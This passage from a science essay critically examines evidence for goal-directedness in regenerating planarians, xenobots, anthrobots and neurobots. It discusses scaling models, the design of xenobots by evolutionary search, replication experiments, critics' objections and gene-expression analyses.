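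Nerves may carry part of this polarity. In *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), including Levin, built a computer model of what determines whether planarians regrow a head or a tail. They tested it with L-shaped cuts that diverted nerve cords within a fragment, and concluded that the nervous system helps to set the head-to-tail axis.

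The worms that look normal are harder for the polarity reading to explain, because their tissue shows no sign of facing the wrong way. But Durant and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. In their model, a signal travels through gap junctions from head to tail and makes the normal outcome more likely after an injury. Octanol interrupts the signal. The regrown tail has an unusual voltage that keeps blocking it, so when the worm is cut again, the head and tail pathways compete and the outcome is random.

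If this is right, a normal-looking worm lacks the signal that would rule out a second head, rather than storing a two-headed target. Three times in four, it grows only one head anyway. The model isn't quite complete as described, since it has head and tail competing at both wounds. If the two wounds chose independently and at even odds, a quarter of the worms would have two heads, but another quarter would have none. All 155 worms recut in water grew at least one head. Perhaps the front wound still has reliable information and only the rear one is left to chance.

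Levin also argues that researchers found the rewritable pattern because they expected a memory, while people who view development as a system that "simply ends up in specific states" had no reason to look for one. This is a fair argument that the idea is useful, but it doesn't show that the pattern is a picture of a worm, and Levin's own diagrams of the experiments show attractors for zero, one and two heads.

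The two-headed worms pass the test of whether the target can be changed separately, and they pass it better than the frogs, the salamanders or the four-eyed planarians. But a system governed by x − x³ would pass it too. The worms show that the end state can be changed and that the change lasts, but whether anything represents that state remains open.

### Keeping proportions without a record

A two-headed worm involves a choice between two kinds of body end, head or tail. A normal fragment has to restore the right proportions whatever its size, which looks more like consulting a plan. Werner, Stückemann and colleagues (2014) showed in *Scaling and Regeneration of Self-Organized Patterns* that a fairly simple chemical system can restore proportions from almost any starting state.

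Werner and colleagues began with an activator and an inhibitor, as Gierer and Meinhardt had for hydra. Cells make both substances in regions, called sources, where there is more activator than inhibitor. A source at one end gives the body a head-to-tail axis. With only these two substances, a longer body gets more sources instead of one larger source, as in hydra aggregates. The team therefore added a third substance, the expander, which all cells make at the same rate. The inhibitor speeds up the breakdown of the expander, and the expander speeds up the breakdown of both the activator and the inhibitor.

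A short calculation shows why the source keeps its proportion. Let f be the fraction of the body that acts as a source, and let ⟨BE⟩ be the average over the body of the inhibitor's concentration, B, multiplied by the expander's, E. Once the pattern is steady, the production of each substance equals its loss:

α_B f = κ_B ⟨BE⟩ for the inhibitor

α_E = κ_E ⟨BE⟩ for the expander

The α terms are rates of production and the κ terms are rates of breakdown. Dividing one equation by the other removes ⟨BE⟩ and leaves

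f = α_E κ_B / (α_B κ_E)

Body length doesn't appear in the formula for f, the fraction of the body that the source takes up. In most of their simulations, Werner and colleagues set α_E to 0.4, α_B to 4 and both κ terms to 2, so f is 0.1. The source then takes up 2 millimetres of a 20-millimetre worm and 0.05 millimetres of a 0.5-millimetre one.

The rest of the pattern scales because the expander's concentration depends on the worm's size. In a worm half as long, the expander settles at four times the concentration. The other substances then break down four times as fast, which halves λ, the same change that scaling required in the shortened embryo.

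Suppose the source is at the tail and someone cuts the last 5 millimetres off a 20-millimetre worm. The 2-millimetre source now fills 40 per cent of the tail piece. Inhibitor builds up in the smaller space and shrinks the source to less than a tenth of the piece. The expander then increases, and the source grows back to a tenth, or 0.5 millimetres. The front piece has no source and makes no inhibitor, so its expander level rises until a new source can form. When Werner and colleagues injected extra expander in another simulation, a second source appeared and then vanished, unlike the extra eyes that planarians keep.

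No part of this system holds a plan, and every cell responds only to the concentrations around it. Yet there is an error signal in it. If the expander changes slowly compared with the other two substances, the equation for its concentration can take the form

dE/dt = (κ_E α_B / κ_B)(f* − f)

where f* is the final fraction. With the values above, this is 4(0.1 − f). The expander rises while the source is less than a tenth of the body and falls while it is more, and these changes push the source back to a tenth. That is negative feedback on a proportion of the whole body, which none of the frog experiments demonstrated. The 0.1 works as a set point, although it exists only as a ratio of four rates, and those rates also build the pattern.

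A group of cells could therefore respond to error, and correct a property that no single cell has, without storing a target anywhere. Anyone who thinks a thermostat has a goal should probably think this system has one too. If real worms work this way, sceptics could not show that their cells lack goals just by showing that they store no plan.

It is uncertain whether cells store a target form or only settle into it. Werner and colleagues predict that morphogen levels and breakdown rates should differ between large and small worms, and that after a cut, a morphogen source should grow past its final size before shrinking back to it. The activity of one planarian gene, *wnt11-5*, rises and falls in a way that resembles this overshoot. Their model covers only a line from head to tail, without organs or head shape. In the reported simulations, it also returns to one source at one end, so it would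 need a second attractor to account for worms that stay two-headed.

### What a record in the cells would look like

By contrast, in the model by Bessonov and colleagues, each cell does keep a record of the total signal it used to receive from the others. They suggest that this record is a stock of channels or other molecules, which the cell builds up to process the signal, in proportion to the signal's strength. When part of the tissue disappears and the signal drops, some of this stock becomes idle and takes part in other reactions, whose products stimulate growth. An experimenter could in principle find the stock and change it without changing the rest of the cell, as the test for a stored r requires.

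The stored record does not fully specify the tissue's shape. If a tissue of three cells loses one, the remaining two still store its distance from them, but a cell in the mirror-image position would send them the same signals. In larger tissues, the rules for placing new cells also matter. Without the rule that no cell may receive more signal than the level it has stored, the simulated tissue grew outside its original outline. The simulations also worked best when the signal weakened with roughly the square of the distance.

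This kind of memory fits some planarian results badly. It restores the original form at its original size, but a planarian fragment becomes a smaller worm. It might explain why two-headed worms stay two-headed, if their cells had time to adjust their stocks to the new anatomy. But the cells of a treated worm that looks normal would have adjusted their stocks to a one-headed body, so the worm should regrow one head every time. Such worms don't always do so, which counts against both a memory that only copies the present anatomy and the idea that their tissue simply has two visible fronts.

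### Experiments that could decide

The easiest test would use small pieces of two-headed worms. A piece cut from between the middle and one of the heads should contain tissue that all faces the same way. If polarity explains the second head, this piece should grow a head at one end and a tail at the other. If every part of the worm stores a two-headed target, as Levin's comparison with distributed memory suggests, it should grow two heads. Durant and colleagues report that two-headed worms remain two-headed after they tear themselves in two to reproduce. At most one of the two pieces can contain the middle, so if both reliably grow a second head, that would be evidence against the simple polarity reading.

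Another test would separate the voltage pattern from the process of regeneration. Researchers could treat uncut two-headed worms with SCH-28080 and wash the drug out completely before cutting them. If the worms then grew one head, the drug would have changed something stored before the injury, not merely suppressed a head as it formed. The reverse experiment would be to give the tail of an untreated worm a head-like voltage without blocking its gap junctions.

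So far, the lasting changes in planarians are between one head and two, and the subtler changes in head shape fade within a month. If voltage encodes a target in any detail, experimenters should eventually be able to set a new one, such as a head width that no planarian normally has, and see it return after several amputations. That result would show that voltage does more than switch between two outcomes.

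In 2016, Durant and colleagues proposed a worm with neoblasts from both a round-headed and a pointed-headed species, which was still only a thought experiment at the time. They suggested that the worm might never stop growing, because neither set of neoblasts could reach its own target.

That doesn't follow from stored targets alone. Suppose that half the cells pull the width of the head towards 8 and the other half pull it towards 12:

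dx/dt = −(k/2)(x − 8) − (k/2)(x − 12) = −k(x − 10)

The head settles at 10 and stops changing, though no cell stores a 10. A head of intermediate shape would therefore be equally consistent with a compromise between two stored targets and with a mixture of cells that has a new attractor and no targets. A round head would suggest that the host's older tissue, such as its muscle, determines the shape, at least until new cells replace that tissue. If the cells kept rebuilding the head from one shape to the other, as Durant and colleagues worry they might, that would be the most informative result, but the experimenter would still have to rule out two attractors with the cells drifting between them.

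## What are xenobots, and whose goals do they serve?

Planarians, hydras and salamanders rebuild the body that their species normally has, so an experimenter can specify the end state before cutting. Xenobots have no usual body, and their builders don't agree on what the word means. In the essay by Blackiston and colleagues, Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot", while Kriegman uses it as a synonym for "reconfigurable organism", the team's technical term. The computer scientist Joshua Bongard defines it as a set of trajectories through "frog attractor space", presumably the range of states that frog cells can settle into.

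Some xenobots are designed by a search program, which has a goal in the sense that it searches for designs that maximize a certain number. Its programmers have goals too, such as delivering drugs inside the body. Whether the cells themselves pursue goals is a separate question, just as a clock's designer can have a purpose without the clock having one.

### Evolving a body in a computer

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) designed the first xenobots from simulated blocks, with passive blocks standing for skin and contractile blocks for heart muscle. The program began with random arrangements of blocks and measured how far each one got from its starting point in ten seconds. It deleted the poor movers, replaced them with randomly altered copies of the better ones, and repeated the process. The team ran this search 100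 times from different random arrangements and kept the best design from each run.

Their first attempt failed. They had simulated dry land and let the timing of every contraction evolve, and the program found designs that bounded along, spending on average 47 per cent of each stride in the air. Real clumps of frog tissue sink and stay in contact with the bottom of the dish, and nobody could have controlled when each heart cell contracted. The team therefore added water to the simulation and randomised the timing. The contractions of block i now followed a wave of the form

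sin(4πt + φᵢ)

where t is the time in seconds, so that each block contracted twice a second, and φᵢ is a random offset between −π/2 and π/2. Two blocks could be out of step by up to a quarter of a second. The search could add a block, remove it or change its type, but it couldn't adjust the offset at that position. A design could no longer succeed through a well-timed sequence of contractions. It needed a shape that turned disorderly contractions into movement in one direction. The new designs touched the ground 93 per cent of the time, up from 53 per cent.

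The team then scrambled the offsets again and ranked the designs by how well they kept moving. They worked down this list and rejected designs with notches narrower than 100 micrometres, about an eighth of the body's length, because living tissue closes smaller gaps. They also rejected designs that were more than half muscle, because muscle uses a lot of energy and they wanted to leave room for other cells, such as sensors, that someone might add later.

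### From the design to a moving piece of tissue

To build the chosen design, the team cut animal caps from early frog embryos. An animal cap is the upper patch of the embryo and becomes skin when cultured alone. They placed tissue that would become heart muscle between two caps, let the layers heal together for an hour, and later carved the joined tissue by hand with fine forceps and a hot wire.

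Frog skin also grows cilia, which would have moved the xenobots in ways the simulation didn't include. The team had therefore injected RNA that suppresses ciliated cells into the embryos before taking the caps from them, so that only the heart muscle, pushing against the dish, could move the xenobots.

The team built six copies of one xenobot design and recorded 27 ten-minute paths. The copies moved in the direction that the simulation had predicted (P < 0.01). The team then turned the same six copies upside down and recorded 22 more paths. The copies moved much less, as did the simulated design when inverted. Drifting on a current wouldn't depend on which side was up, so this is good evidence that the body's shape and the position of its muscle produced the movement, at least for this design.

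Covering distance was the goal of the search program, which finished before anyone cut the tissue. Nothing in the design measures how far the xenobot has gone. The team could also give the same feature a new purpose by changing the score. Some designs that evolved to cover distance had a hole through the middle, which reduced drag. In a later search, the team treated the hole as a pouch and scored designs on how far they carried an object. The team made a real xenobot with a hole, but it had no muscle, so only simulated ones carried anything.

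Two xenobots would often collide, stick together and circle each other several times before parting. This social-looking behaviour doesn't require any attraction between xenobots, because the simulation had also predicted it using only soft blocks and physical forces.

The simulation treated the timing of the heart cells' contractions as random, but in the real xenobots the cells began to contract together, as they do in a heart. The search hadn't selected for this coordination between neighbouring cells, but it helped the xenobots move, which benefited the builders.

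### Spheres that swim

*A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues, 2021) describes xenobots that the team made by letting frog cells organise themselves, without sculpting or an evolved design. These xenobots swim with the cilia of normal frog skin instead of heart muscle. An animal cap left in a mild salt solution closes into a ball of about 3,000 cells and grows cilia within days. *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same happens if someone separates the cells and brings them back together. The spheres typically swim in a corkscrew path for 10 to 14 days, until they run out of the yolk inherited from the egg.

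Blackiston and colleagues also gave the cells a protein that changes under light of a specific wavelength, and described it as a writable molecular memory. Experimenters can check the protein to find out whether a xenobot has been exposed to that light. The builders added it for this purpose, which doesn't require the xenobot itself to use the record.

The spheres heal after damage, so wound closure is the most obvious candidate for something the cells themselves regulate. But closing a sphere's surface also restores the body's shape, so the cells could be regulating either one. As with Wright's plankton, telling the two apart requires a case where one happens without the other.

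The sculpted xenobots do this to some extent. They also closed cuts, but the same kind of tissue fills in a notch narrower than 100 micrometres even when the notch is part of the design. So the cells seem to be closing gaps, whether or not this restores the shape. Kriegman and colleagues write that xenobots maintain the shape imposed on them, and larger notches did last, but that could simply mean the cells stay where they are once the edges have healed. It would be more informative to cut off a sculpted limb and see whether the tissue rebuilds it.

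### Gathering loose cells

Groups of xenobots had already pushed inert particles into piles as they swam. For the replication study, Kriegman and colleagues replaced the particles with loose cells from the animal caps of other frog embryos.

Researchers put 12 swimming spheres in a dish six centimetres wide, among about 60,000 loose cells, and left them for 20 hours. The spheres pushed some of the loose cells together, and those cells stuck to each other. Over about five days, piles of at least 50 cells became ciliated balls that could swim. No such balls formed in dishes without the spheres, at any density of cells the team tried, so the pushing was necessary.

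The experimenters did much of the remaining work. They separated the cells, moved the new balls to a clean dish and washed away whatever hadn't joined a pile. After five or six days, they put the 12 largest offspring among a fresh supply of loose cells. Even so, the offspring became smaller and fewer with each round, until they were too small to swim.

The team then used a search program to find parents that would keep the process going for longer. Each search began with 16 random body shapes, and the program tested nine copies of each shape together in a simulated dish. The score was

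f = g + s/p

where g is the number of generations of offspring, s is the size of the largest pile at the end, and p is the size a pile needs to become a swimmer, which the team set at 108 blocks. A shape that produced one generation and then a largest pile of 54 blocks scored 1.5. Counting partial piles allowed the program to compare shapes even when none of them had produced any offspring.

After 49 searches, the best shape that the team could build was a C, whose opening catches loose cells and pushes them along. Blackiston carved the parents by hand, and they lasted longer than the spheres:

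| First parents | Generations of offspring in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 |
| C-shapes | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |

A fungal infection ended the run of two among the C-shapes. The best C-shape run used 91 loose cells per square millimetre and the best sphere run used 150, so a denser supply of cells doesn't explain the C-shapes' success. However, the comparison includes only eight runs.

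Press accounts can make the process sound more dependable than this. In the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*, Kriegman says that the C-shaped parents built children, who built grandchildren, and so on to great-great-grandchildren. That is four generations of offspring (five generations counting the original parents), which matches the best of the three runs.

The C-shaped parents produced spherical offspring, so the C-shape was not inherited. Kriegman and colleagues attribute the spherical form to surface tension. The C-shape helped the next generation by making the first offspring larger. Across the eight runs, the number of generations correlated closely with the size of the first offspring (rank correlation 0.93).

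So the search program's goal was to increase the number of generations, and it is hard to find evidence that the xenobots pursue that goal. They also push inert particles into piles, so the gathering doesn't seem to depend on whether the piles can become new xenobots. In the simulations, the program could also increase the number of generations by placing walls in the dish to guide the spheres, without changing the spheres themselves. If xenobots were trying to make offspring, we would expect the gathering to respond to its results, for instance by slowing once there were enough large piles and picking up again when an experimenter removed some.

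The builders wanted to find replicators that do useful work while replicating. They simulated C-shaped swimmers in a dish with tiny batteries, lights and loose wires. As the swimmers moved, they sometimes pushed a wire into place and turned on a light. After each stage, the program divided the offspring between two new dishes, each with another unfinished circuit. The total number of lights grew roughly with the square of the number of divisions, reaching 5,024 after 50 divisions. Kriegman and colleagues say the swimmers closed the circuits inadvertently. The work is useful because the dish was arranged so that random pushing would sometimes produce the result the builders wanted.

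Once the cells are in a pile, they stick together, pull themselves into a compact ball and form skin with working cilia. The same cells also do this without parent xenobots if an experimenter pushes them together.

### Swimmers from the human airway

Anthrobots grow from adult human cells rather than embryonic ones, and nobody has to sculpt them. In *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) grew cells from the airways of adult donors in a gel for two weeks. The cells formed small hollow balls with their cilia on the inside, where the beating couldn't propel them. The researchers then dissolved the gel and moved the balls to liquid in a dish that cells don't stick to. Within a week, many had cilia on the outside and could swim.

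The researchers changed the surroundings because they thought contact with the gel was keeping the cilia inside. If they are right, the cells regulate which end faces the surrounding material, and the researchers used this to turn the balls inside out. They did not use a search program. They wanted a way to make large numbers of moving structures, eventually from a patient's own cells.

Anthrobots are less uniform than the phrase "self-constructing" might suggest. Of 2,281 balls, about half never moved, although most of these had cilia. Some anthrobots form when separate balls merge, although the 2023 study describes each as starting from a single cell. *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 28 followed over time, 16 remained single cells. Of the 12 that grew, nine formed by merging and only three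 came from one ancestral cell.

To classify how anthrobots move, Gumuskaya and colleagues filmed about 200 of them for five hours and divided their paths into 30-second pieces. A program sorted the pieces into four groups: circles, straight lines, curves and an irregular remainder. Circling was the most persistent. After a piece of circling, the next piece was also circling 92.1 per cent of the time. If that chance is the same at every step, a bout of circling lasts on average

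30 / (1 − 0.921) ≈ 380 seconds

or a little over six minutes. Straight swimming, at 80 per cent, lasts for two and a half minutes, and irregular movement for only about 50 seconds.

The researchers also measured the bodies of about 350 anthrobots, which fell into three types. The smallest were smooth and round, with cilia spread evenly over the surface. The medium-sized ones had cilia concentrated on one side. The largest were irregular, with cilia all over. Most anthrobots that swam in straight lines were the large type, and 88 per cent of those that circled had one-sided cilia. None of the anthrobots known to travel were the small round type, perhaps because evenly spread cilia push in all directions and the forces cancel out.

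Gumuskaya and colleagues say that the causal link needs more work, since these are only correlations. But the correlations suggest that an anthrobot circles because of where its cilia are, much as a boat rowed with one oar does. If so, its persistent style of movement would be a consequence of its body, and it would not need to correct its course.

### The scratched neurons

Gumuskaya and colleagues next grew a flat sheet of human neurons in a dish, scraped a gap through it and put anthrobots in the gap. Some of them followed its edge. Among the 13 that the researchers examined in more detail, those with a moderate tendency to turn followed the edge best. Anthrobots that hardly turned had little contact with it, while those that turned a lot spun in place or veered away. A suitable rate of turning may therefore be enough to make an anthrobot follow the edge, even if it appears to be seeking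 the edge out.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers crowded anthrobots together until they fused into larger clumps, then placed these by hand across the gap as bridges. Five of the ten bridges stayed attached to both sides for three days. Under all five, neurons grew across the gap, about as densely as in the undamaged sheet. The rest of the scratch remained open. A piece of agarose gel, which pressed on the neurons but wasn't alive, produced no such growth after four days.

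The gel makes it unlikely that simple contact or pressure caused the repair, but it doesn't show that the tissue had to be an anthrobot. A clump of airway cells with its cilia facing inward, or a clump of other living human cells, might release the same substances, so testing one would be a useful further control. Gumuskaya and colleagues say they don't yet know which of the anthrobots' properties matter.

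The phrase "anthrobots heal neurons" also leaves out the roles of the researchers and the neurons. The researchers wanted to close the gap and chose where to put the bridge, and the neurons grew. The anthrobots did contribute, but they could have done so by leaking a growth-promoting substance wherever they happened to be. To show that anthrobots regulate the repair, researchers would have to find that they behave differently beside a gap than beside an intact sheet, and that the difference fades as the gap closes.

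### Adding neurons

Xenobots and anthrobots have no neurons. In *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) added neurons to frog xenobots and called the results neurobots. The researchers wanted to see how neurons arrange themselves in a body they didn't evolve in. As with anthrobots, no program designed the body or scored its behaviour.

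A freshly cut animal cap takes about half an hour to curl into a bowl and close. Before it closed, the researchers placed a clump of future neurons inside. They had made the clump from animal cap cells kept apart from one another for three hours, long enough to turn future skin cells into future neurons. For comparison, they made sham neurobots, whose implanted cells they had kept apart for no more than 30 minutes so they didn't become neurons.

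The implants grew into neurons with long branches, some of which reached towards the surface. A protein that lights up in the presence of calcium showed that the neurons were active. No two neurobots had the same wiring, which isn't surprising since the implants varied in size.

Neurobots were larger and longer than plain xenobots, while the shams were not, so the neurons probably caused the change in shape. Their effect on movement is harder to establish. Fotowat and colleagues measured how complicated each path was by counting the separate rhythms in it. An animal swimming in a steady circle of radius R has the position

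x = R cos ωt, y = R sin ωt

which contains one rhythm, ω, and scores 1. If the centre of that circle also moves slowly around a larger circle, the path looks like a spirograph drawing, contains two rhythms and scores 2. An animal that stays still scores 0.

On average, neurobots scored higher for complexity than plain xenobots (P = 0.039) and were less likely to sit still, but they didn't travel farther or faster. The shams' scores also rose somewhat. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but Fotowat and colleagues conclude that at least part of the neurobots' extra complexity has causes other than signals from neurons. Neurobots with more nerve growth didn't have reliably more complex paths. They did have fewer ciliated cells for their size, which could change how they swim without any nerve signals.

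The researchers then tried pentylenetetrazole, a drug that causes seizures in animals by blocking receptors for GABA, a chemical that usually quiets neurons. They recorded 16 neurobots and 16 plain xenobots three times in ordinary liquid and once in the drug. In the drug, the paths of 14 of the 16 plain xenobots became simpler. Some neurobots' paths became simpler and others more complex, with no significant average change. The difference between the two groups was significant (P = 0.01). The researchers found no such difference when they moved other neurobots and plain xenobots to ordinary liquid instead of the drug for the fourth recording.

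This fits the idea that neurons influence the movement, but the drug also changed xenobots that have no neurons, so it must affect other cells too. One possible route is through the skin's mucus-producing cells, which also have GABA receptors. The test compared neurobots only with plain xenobots. Including shams would have helped separate the effect of neurons from the effect of any implant. Fotowat and colleagues suggest a much more direct test, which is to switch the neurons on with light and watch the flow the cilia produce.

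Even if neurons do control the cilia, complexity doesn't make a path more purposeful. A spirograph draws elaborate curves without correcting anything. A more relevant experiment would be to give neurobots something to approach or avoid, move it, and see whether they change course.

### Xenobots and their relatives on the five tests

The ciliated spheres pass the test of reaching the same end from different starting points, if the experimenter defines that end only as a ball with cilia on the outside. Frog cells form such a ball from an intact patch, from separated cells or from a pile that other xenobots pushed together. But surface tension explains the ball shape, and these cells make ciliated skin when left alone.

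The evidence that xenobots reach the same goal by different means is weaker than it may look. Some move by muscle and others by cilia, but only because their builders blocked the cilia and added the muscle. A sphere that lost its cilia and found another way to swim would be much stronger evidence.

Wound closure is the best evidence that the cells respond to error, because it happens only after a cut. The error seems to be local, though, since the cells at the edge of a cut face a gap whatever the shape of the rest of the xenobot. The heart cells' shared rhythm is more plausibly a property of the group, because a single cell can't be in step by itself. But pendulum clocks on the same wall can also fall into step, even though each responds only to small pushes from the other.

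The C-shaped xenobots offer an unusually clean way to test for a target that someone can change separately. Their builders chose the shape, so neither evolution nor normal frog development could have supplied it as a goal. If someone cut off one arm of the C and the tissue grew it back, the cells would have adopted the builders' shape as their own goal. If the stump only healed over, the C would have been the builders' goal but not the cells'.

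## Are xenobots new organisms or ordinary ciliated tissue?

The C-shape was new, but the simplest xenobot, an uncarved sphere that swims with its cilia, existed long before the name. Developmental biologists have cut animal caps from frog embryos for decades, often to study how cell fate is determined. In the joint essay with colleagues, Blackiston agrees with critics that biologists already knew this tissue could move by itself.

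Intact embryos move in the same way. *Mucociliary Wnt signaling promotes cilia biogenesis and beating* describes embryos of a related frog, *Xenopus tropicalis*, that glide slowly forward on a layer of gel because their skin cilia beat from head to tail. The researchers measure how well the cilia work by the average gliding speed of a batch of embryos. Kriegman notes that early tadpoles glide at the same speed as the tissue cut from them.

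Jamie Davies, a developmental biologist at the University of Edinburgh, says in Scientific American's *Robots Made from Human Cells Can Move on Their Own* that most frog embryo researchers "could not really see what the fuss was about" with xenobots. Davies, who has written a review article with Levin, is no more impressed by anthrobots. Davies calls their swimming an accidental function, because ordinary mechanics will make any clump with beating cilia swim once it is freed from its gel.

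Other laboratories had also grown balls of human airway cells since the early 2010s, some with their cilia on the outside. They generally kept the balls in gel because they wanted models of the lung, for example to find drugs for cystic fibrosis, and did not study how the balls would behave if released. Levin replies to the critics that the balls deserve study as organism-like things in their own right. According to Scientific American, his team considers each type of anthrobot, with its typical shape and way of moving, an inherent target structure for the cells.

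That claim is much stronger than the claim that anthrobots swim. The team found the types by sorting finished anthrobots, and the types also differ in size, so one-sided cilia may simply tend to form at medium size. An experimenter could test this by cutting a circling anthrobot down to the size of the small, round type and checking whether the piece regained cilia on one side or became evenly covered.

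### Healing, working together and replicating

In *Xenobots*, the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler doubts that the first muscle-driven designs heal. Knoepfler sees only tissue aggregating back together in a video of a cut xenobot. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes a later experiment in which researchers cut spherical xenobots about halfway through with a scalpel. Cells moved towards the wound and its edges contracted. All the xenobots survived, and they were spheres again within 15 minutes.

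Contracting edges suggest that the tissue does more than stick to itself. But Kriegman writes that the healing is consistent with models of sticky particles that adhere blindly. A drop of water cut with a blade also becomes round again. So a weaker form of Knoepfler's doubt remains, because the healing may only be the local closing of gaps.

Knoepfler also doubts news reports that xenobots work together, and seems right that objects can end up in the same place in a dish without cooperating. The objection that xenobots have no nervous system is weaker, because the cells of every early embryo coordinate without one. Knoepfler compares a xenobot to a skin biopsy, which stays alive for a while without being an organism.

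After the replication experiments, Tufts Now's *In a First, Scientists Create Tiny Multicellular Organisms That Can Replicate* (2021) announced "a new biological organism that can self-replicate". Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?* reports that John Timmer, the science editor of Ars Technica, objected to the word "replicate". He thought the team had found a good way to get moving clumps of cells to gather other cells into smaller clumps, but that these were not true copies.

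The objection that xenobots don't copy themselves is strongest for the C-shaped ones, whose offspring are spheres. A spherical xenobot that produces a smaller sphere comes closer to copying itself. But copying matters partly because natural selection needs offspring to inherit their parents' differences, and the offspring did not inherit the C-shape, the one difference that clearly helped. Blackiston calls the process fragile and says it requires the investigator to set several conditions carefully.

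### What the builders concede

In the essay, Blackiston doesn't consider the designs organisms by any definition and thinks biologists should keep calling an unmodified animal cap an animal cap, but defends "machine" and "robot" for tissue that someone has designed to do a job. Some periodicals have reported that xenobots have cognition, or that the cells spontaneously invent new behaviours. Blackiston, who built all the designs that existed when the essay appeared, writes that the data support neither claim, and has withdrawn from several articles over such misreporting. Pioneer Works reports that Blackiston asked its writer to avoid "cognitive terms" such as "goal".

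Kriegman describes how easily a xenobot's movements can mislead an observer. A xenobot may suddenly turn round, as if it had made a decision, or return to an object several times, as if it were curious. But a bundle of motors with no senses does the same things when it tips into a new orientation. Kriegman accepts that the individual cells sense their surroundings and signal to their neighbours, but says that no known mechanism links what a xenobot senses to how it moves as a whole.

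In the same essay, Levin calls a xenobot a "proto-organism" that frog skin cells form by default when they no longer receive signals from the rest of the embryo. Those signals normally make the cells form a flat barrier. Evolution never selected for the xenobot's swimming body, and Levin argues that nobody could have predicted it from the genome. He invites readers to register predictions about what else the cells will do.

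Registered predictions would be very useful because they would fix the end state before the experiment. The argument about default behaviour is less convincing. Skin cilia already push the embryo along, so cells don't gain the ability to produce movement by leaving it. The most obvious change is in shape, because a loose patch of skin can close into a ball. Levin also accepts that, once someone has discovered what xenobots can do, ordinary physics can explain it in terms of known parts such as cilia and adhesion proteins. He and Davies therefore largely agree on the mechanism.

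Bongard replies that the critics rely on divisions that don't exist in nature, such as the one between organism and machine. A computer's program is separate from the machine that runs it, but Bongard finds no such separation in replicating xenobots. They contain no instruction to find loose cells and push them together. Their shape determines how they move, which determines what they gather. Bongard may well be right about the categories, but his example adds to the evidence that xenobots don't pursue replication as a goal.

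*A Matter of Time* (2026) also advises against simply calling xenobots organisms, robots or agents, and treats them as a stress test for theories of agency rather than decisive evidence. Other sources are less cautious. *Cognition spaces* (2026) describes the collective behaviour of xenobots and anthrobots as goal-directed, and Tufts University's *Scientists Create Novel Organism With Primitive Nervous System* calls neurobots a "novel organism", a label Blackiston refuses to apply to xenobots.

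Deciding whether xenobots are organisms wouldn't settle whether they pursue goals, since a thermostat regulates temperature without being an organism. Whether they are organisms matters more under Bourrat and Barron's criterion of self-maintenance and reproduction, which xenobots meet poorly because they depend on leftover yolk and on loose cells supplied by an experimenter.

### Which genes does a xenobot use?

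If xenobots were only skin, their cells should use roughly the same genes as skin. In *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) compared unsculpted xenobots with normal embryos of the same age. They measured transcripts, the RNA copies that cells make from genes. Each xenobot contains little RNA, so they combined 50 xenobots in each of three xenobot samples and 10 whole embryos in each of three embryo samples.

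Of 28,009 transcripts, 5,053 were much less abundant in xenobots, which is unsurprising because they have no gut, muscle or brain. Another 1,962 were more than four times as abundant. The team then removed transcripts whose abundance skin alone might explain.

| Step | Transcripts left |
|---|---|
| Much more abundant in xenobots than in whole embryos | 1,962 |
| Remove genes used by the cells that give rise to skin | 1,742 |
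| Identify unnamed genes, then drop duplicates and those still unidentified | 1,078 |
| Remove genes used by four types of mature skin cell | 795 |
| Keep only those with a human counterpart | 537 |

These steps were necessary because only about 10 per cent of an embryo comes from the layer that xenobots are made of. Suppose that each skin cell makes 100 copies of some transcript and other cells make none. Pure skin then averages 100 copies per cell, but a whole embryo averages only about 10. The transcript looks ten times as abundant in xenobots even though the skin cells have not changed.

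The subtraction works only if the list of skin genes is complete. Pai and colleagues took their list from frog embryos at stage 22 of development, but the embryos in the comparison were at stage 35 or 36. They explain that no suitable data existed for the later stage and that skin cells have already become distinct types by stage 22. Even so, a gene that turns on in ordinary skin between the two stages would be missing from the list and could count as unique to xenobots.

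Some skin genes seem to have stayed in the analysis, because genes for cilia and their motor proteins were still among the most prominent groups after the team had removed every gene on its list for ciliated cells. Pai and colleagues propose that xenobots may be replacing their ciliated cells quickly, and they cite earlier work showing that xenobots have more than twice the embryo's density of these cells. An incomplete list would also explain the result. The obvious controls are skin peeled from stage 35 embryos and analysed immediately, which would show gene activity in normal skin at that age, and skin grown in culture but prevented from closing into a ball, which would show whether the new shape matters.

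The study shows that xenobots differ greatly from whole embryos. The xenobots' saltier liquid is an unlikely cause, because embryos kept in it differed from other embryos in only six transcripts. The team also looked for genes that mark the inner layers xenobots lack or that lay out the body axes, and found none among the genes that had become more active in xenobots. A planarian fragment without a head soon switches on head genes, but xenobots show no comparable sign of trying to replace the rest of the frog.

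### Are xenobots more variable than embryos?

Pai and colleagues also report that gene activity varies more among xenobots than among embryos. They suggest that the cells are exploring different patterns of gene activity to adapt to their new form. That would bear on whether the cells pursue goals, since a group that tried several patterns and kept whichever worked would be varying its means to reach an end.

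But the team never measured individual xenobots. It estimated how much they varied from the differences between samples. An average over *n* individuals varies less than the individuals do, by a factor of √*n*, so the team reversed this averaging with

CV = √n × s/m

where *s* is the standard deviation between the three samples, *m* is their mean, and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the estimated spread among individuals relative to the mean. Across all the genes, the average CV was 2.61 for xenobots and 1.25 for embryos.

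Dividing by √50 and √10 recovers the variation the team observed between samples, about 0.37 for xenobots and 0.40 for embryos. These are nearly equal, so the large difference comes from multiplying the xenobot figure by 7.1 and the embryo figure by 3.2.

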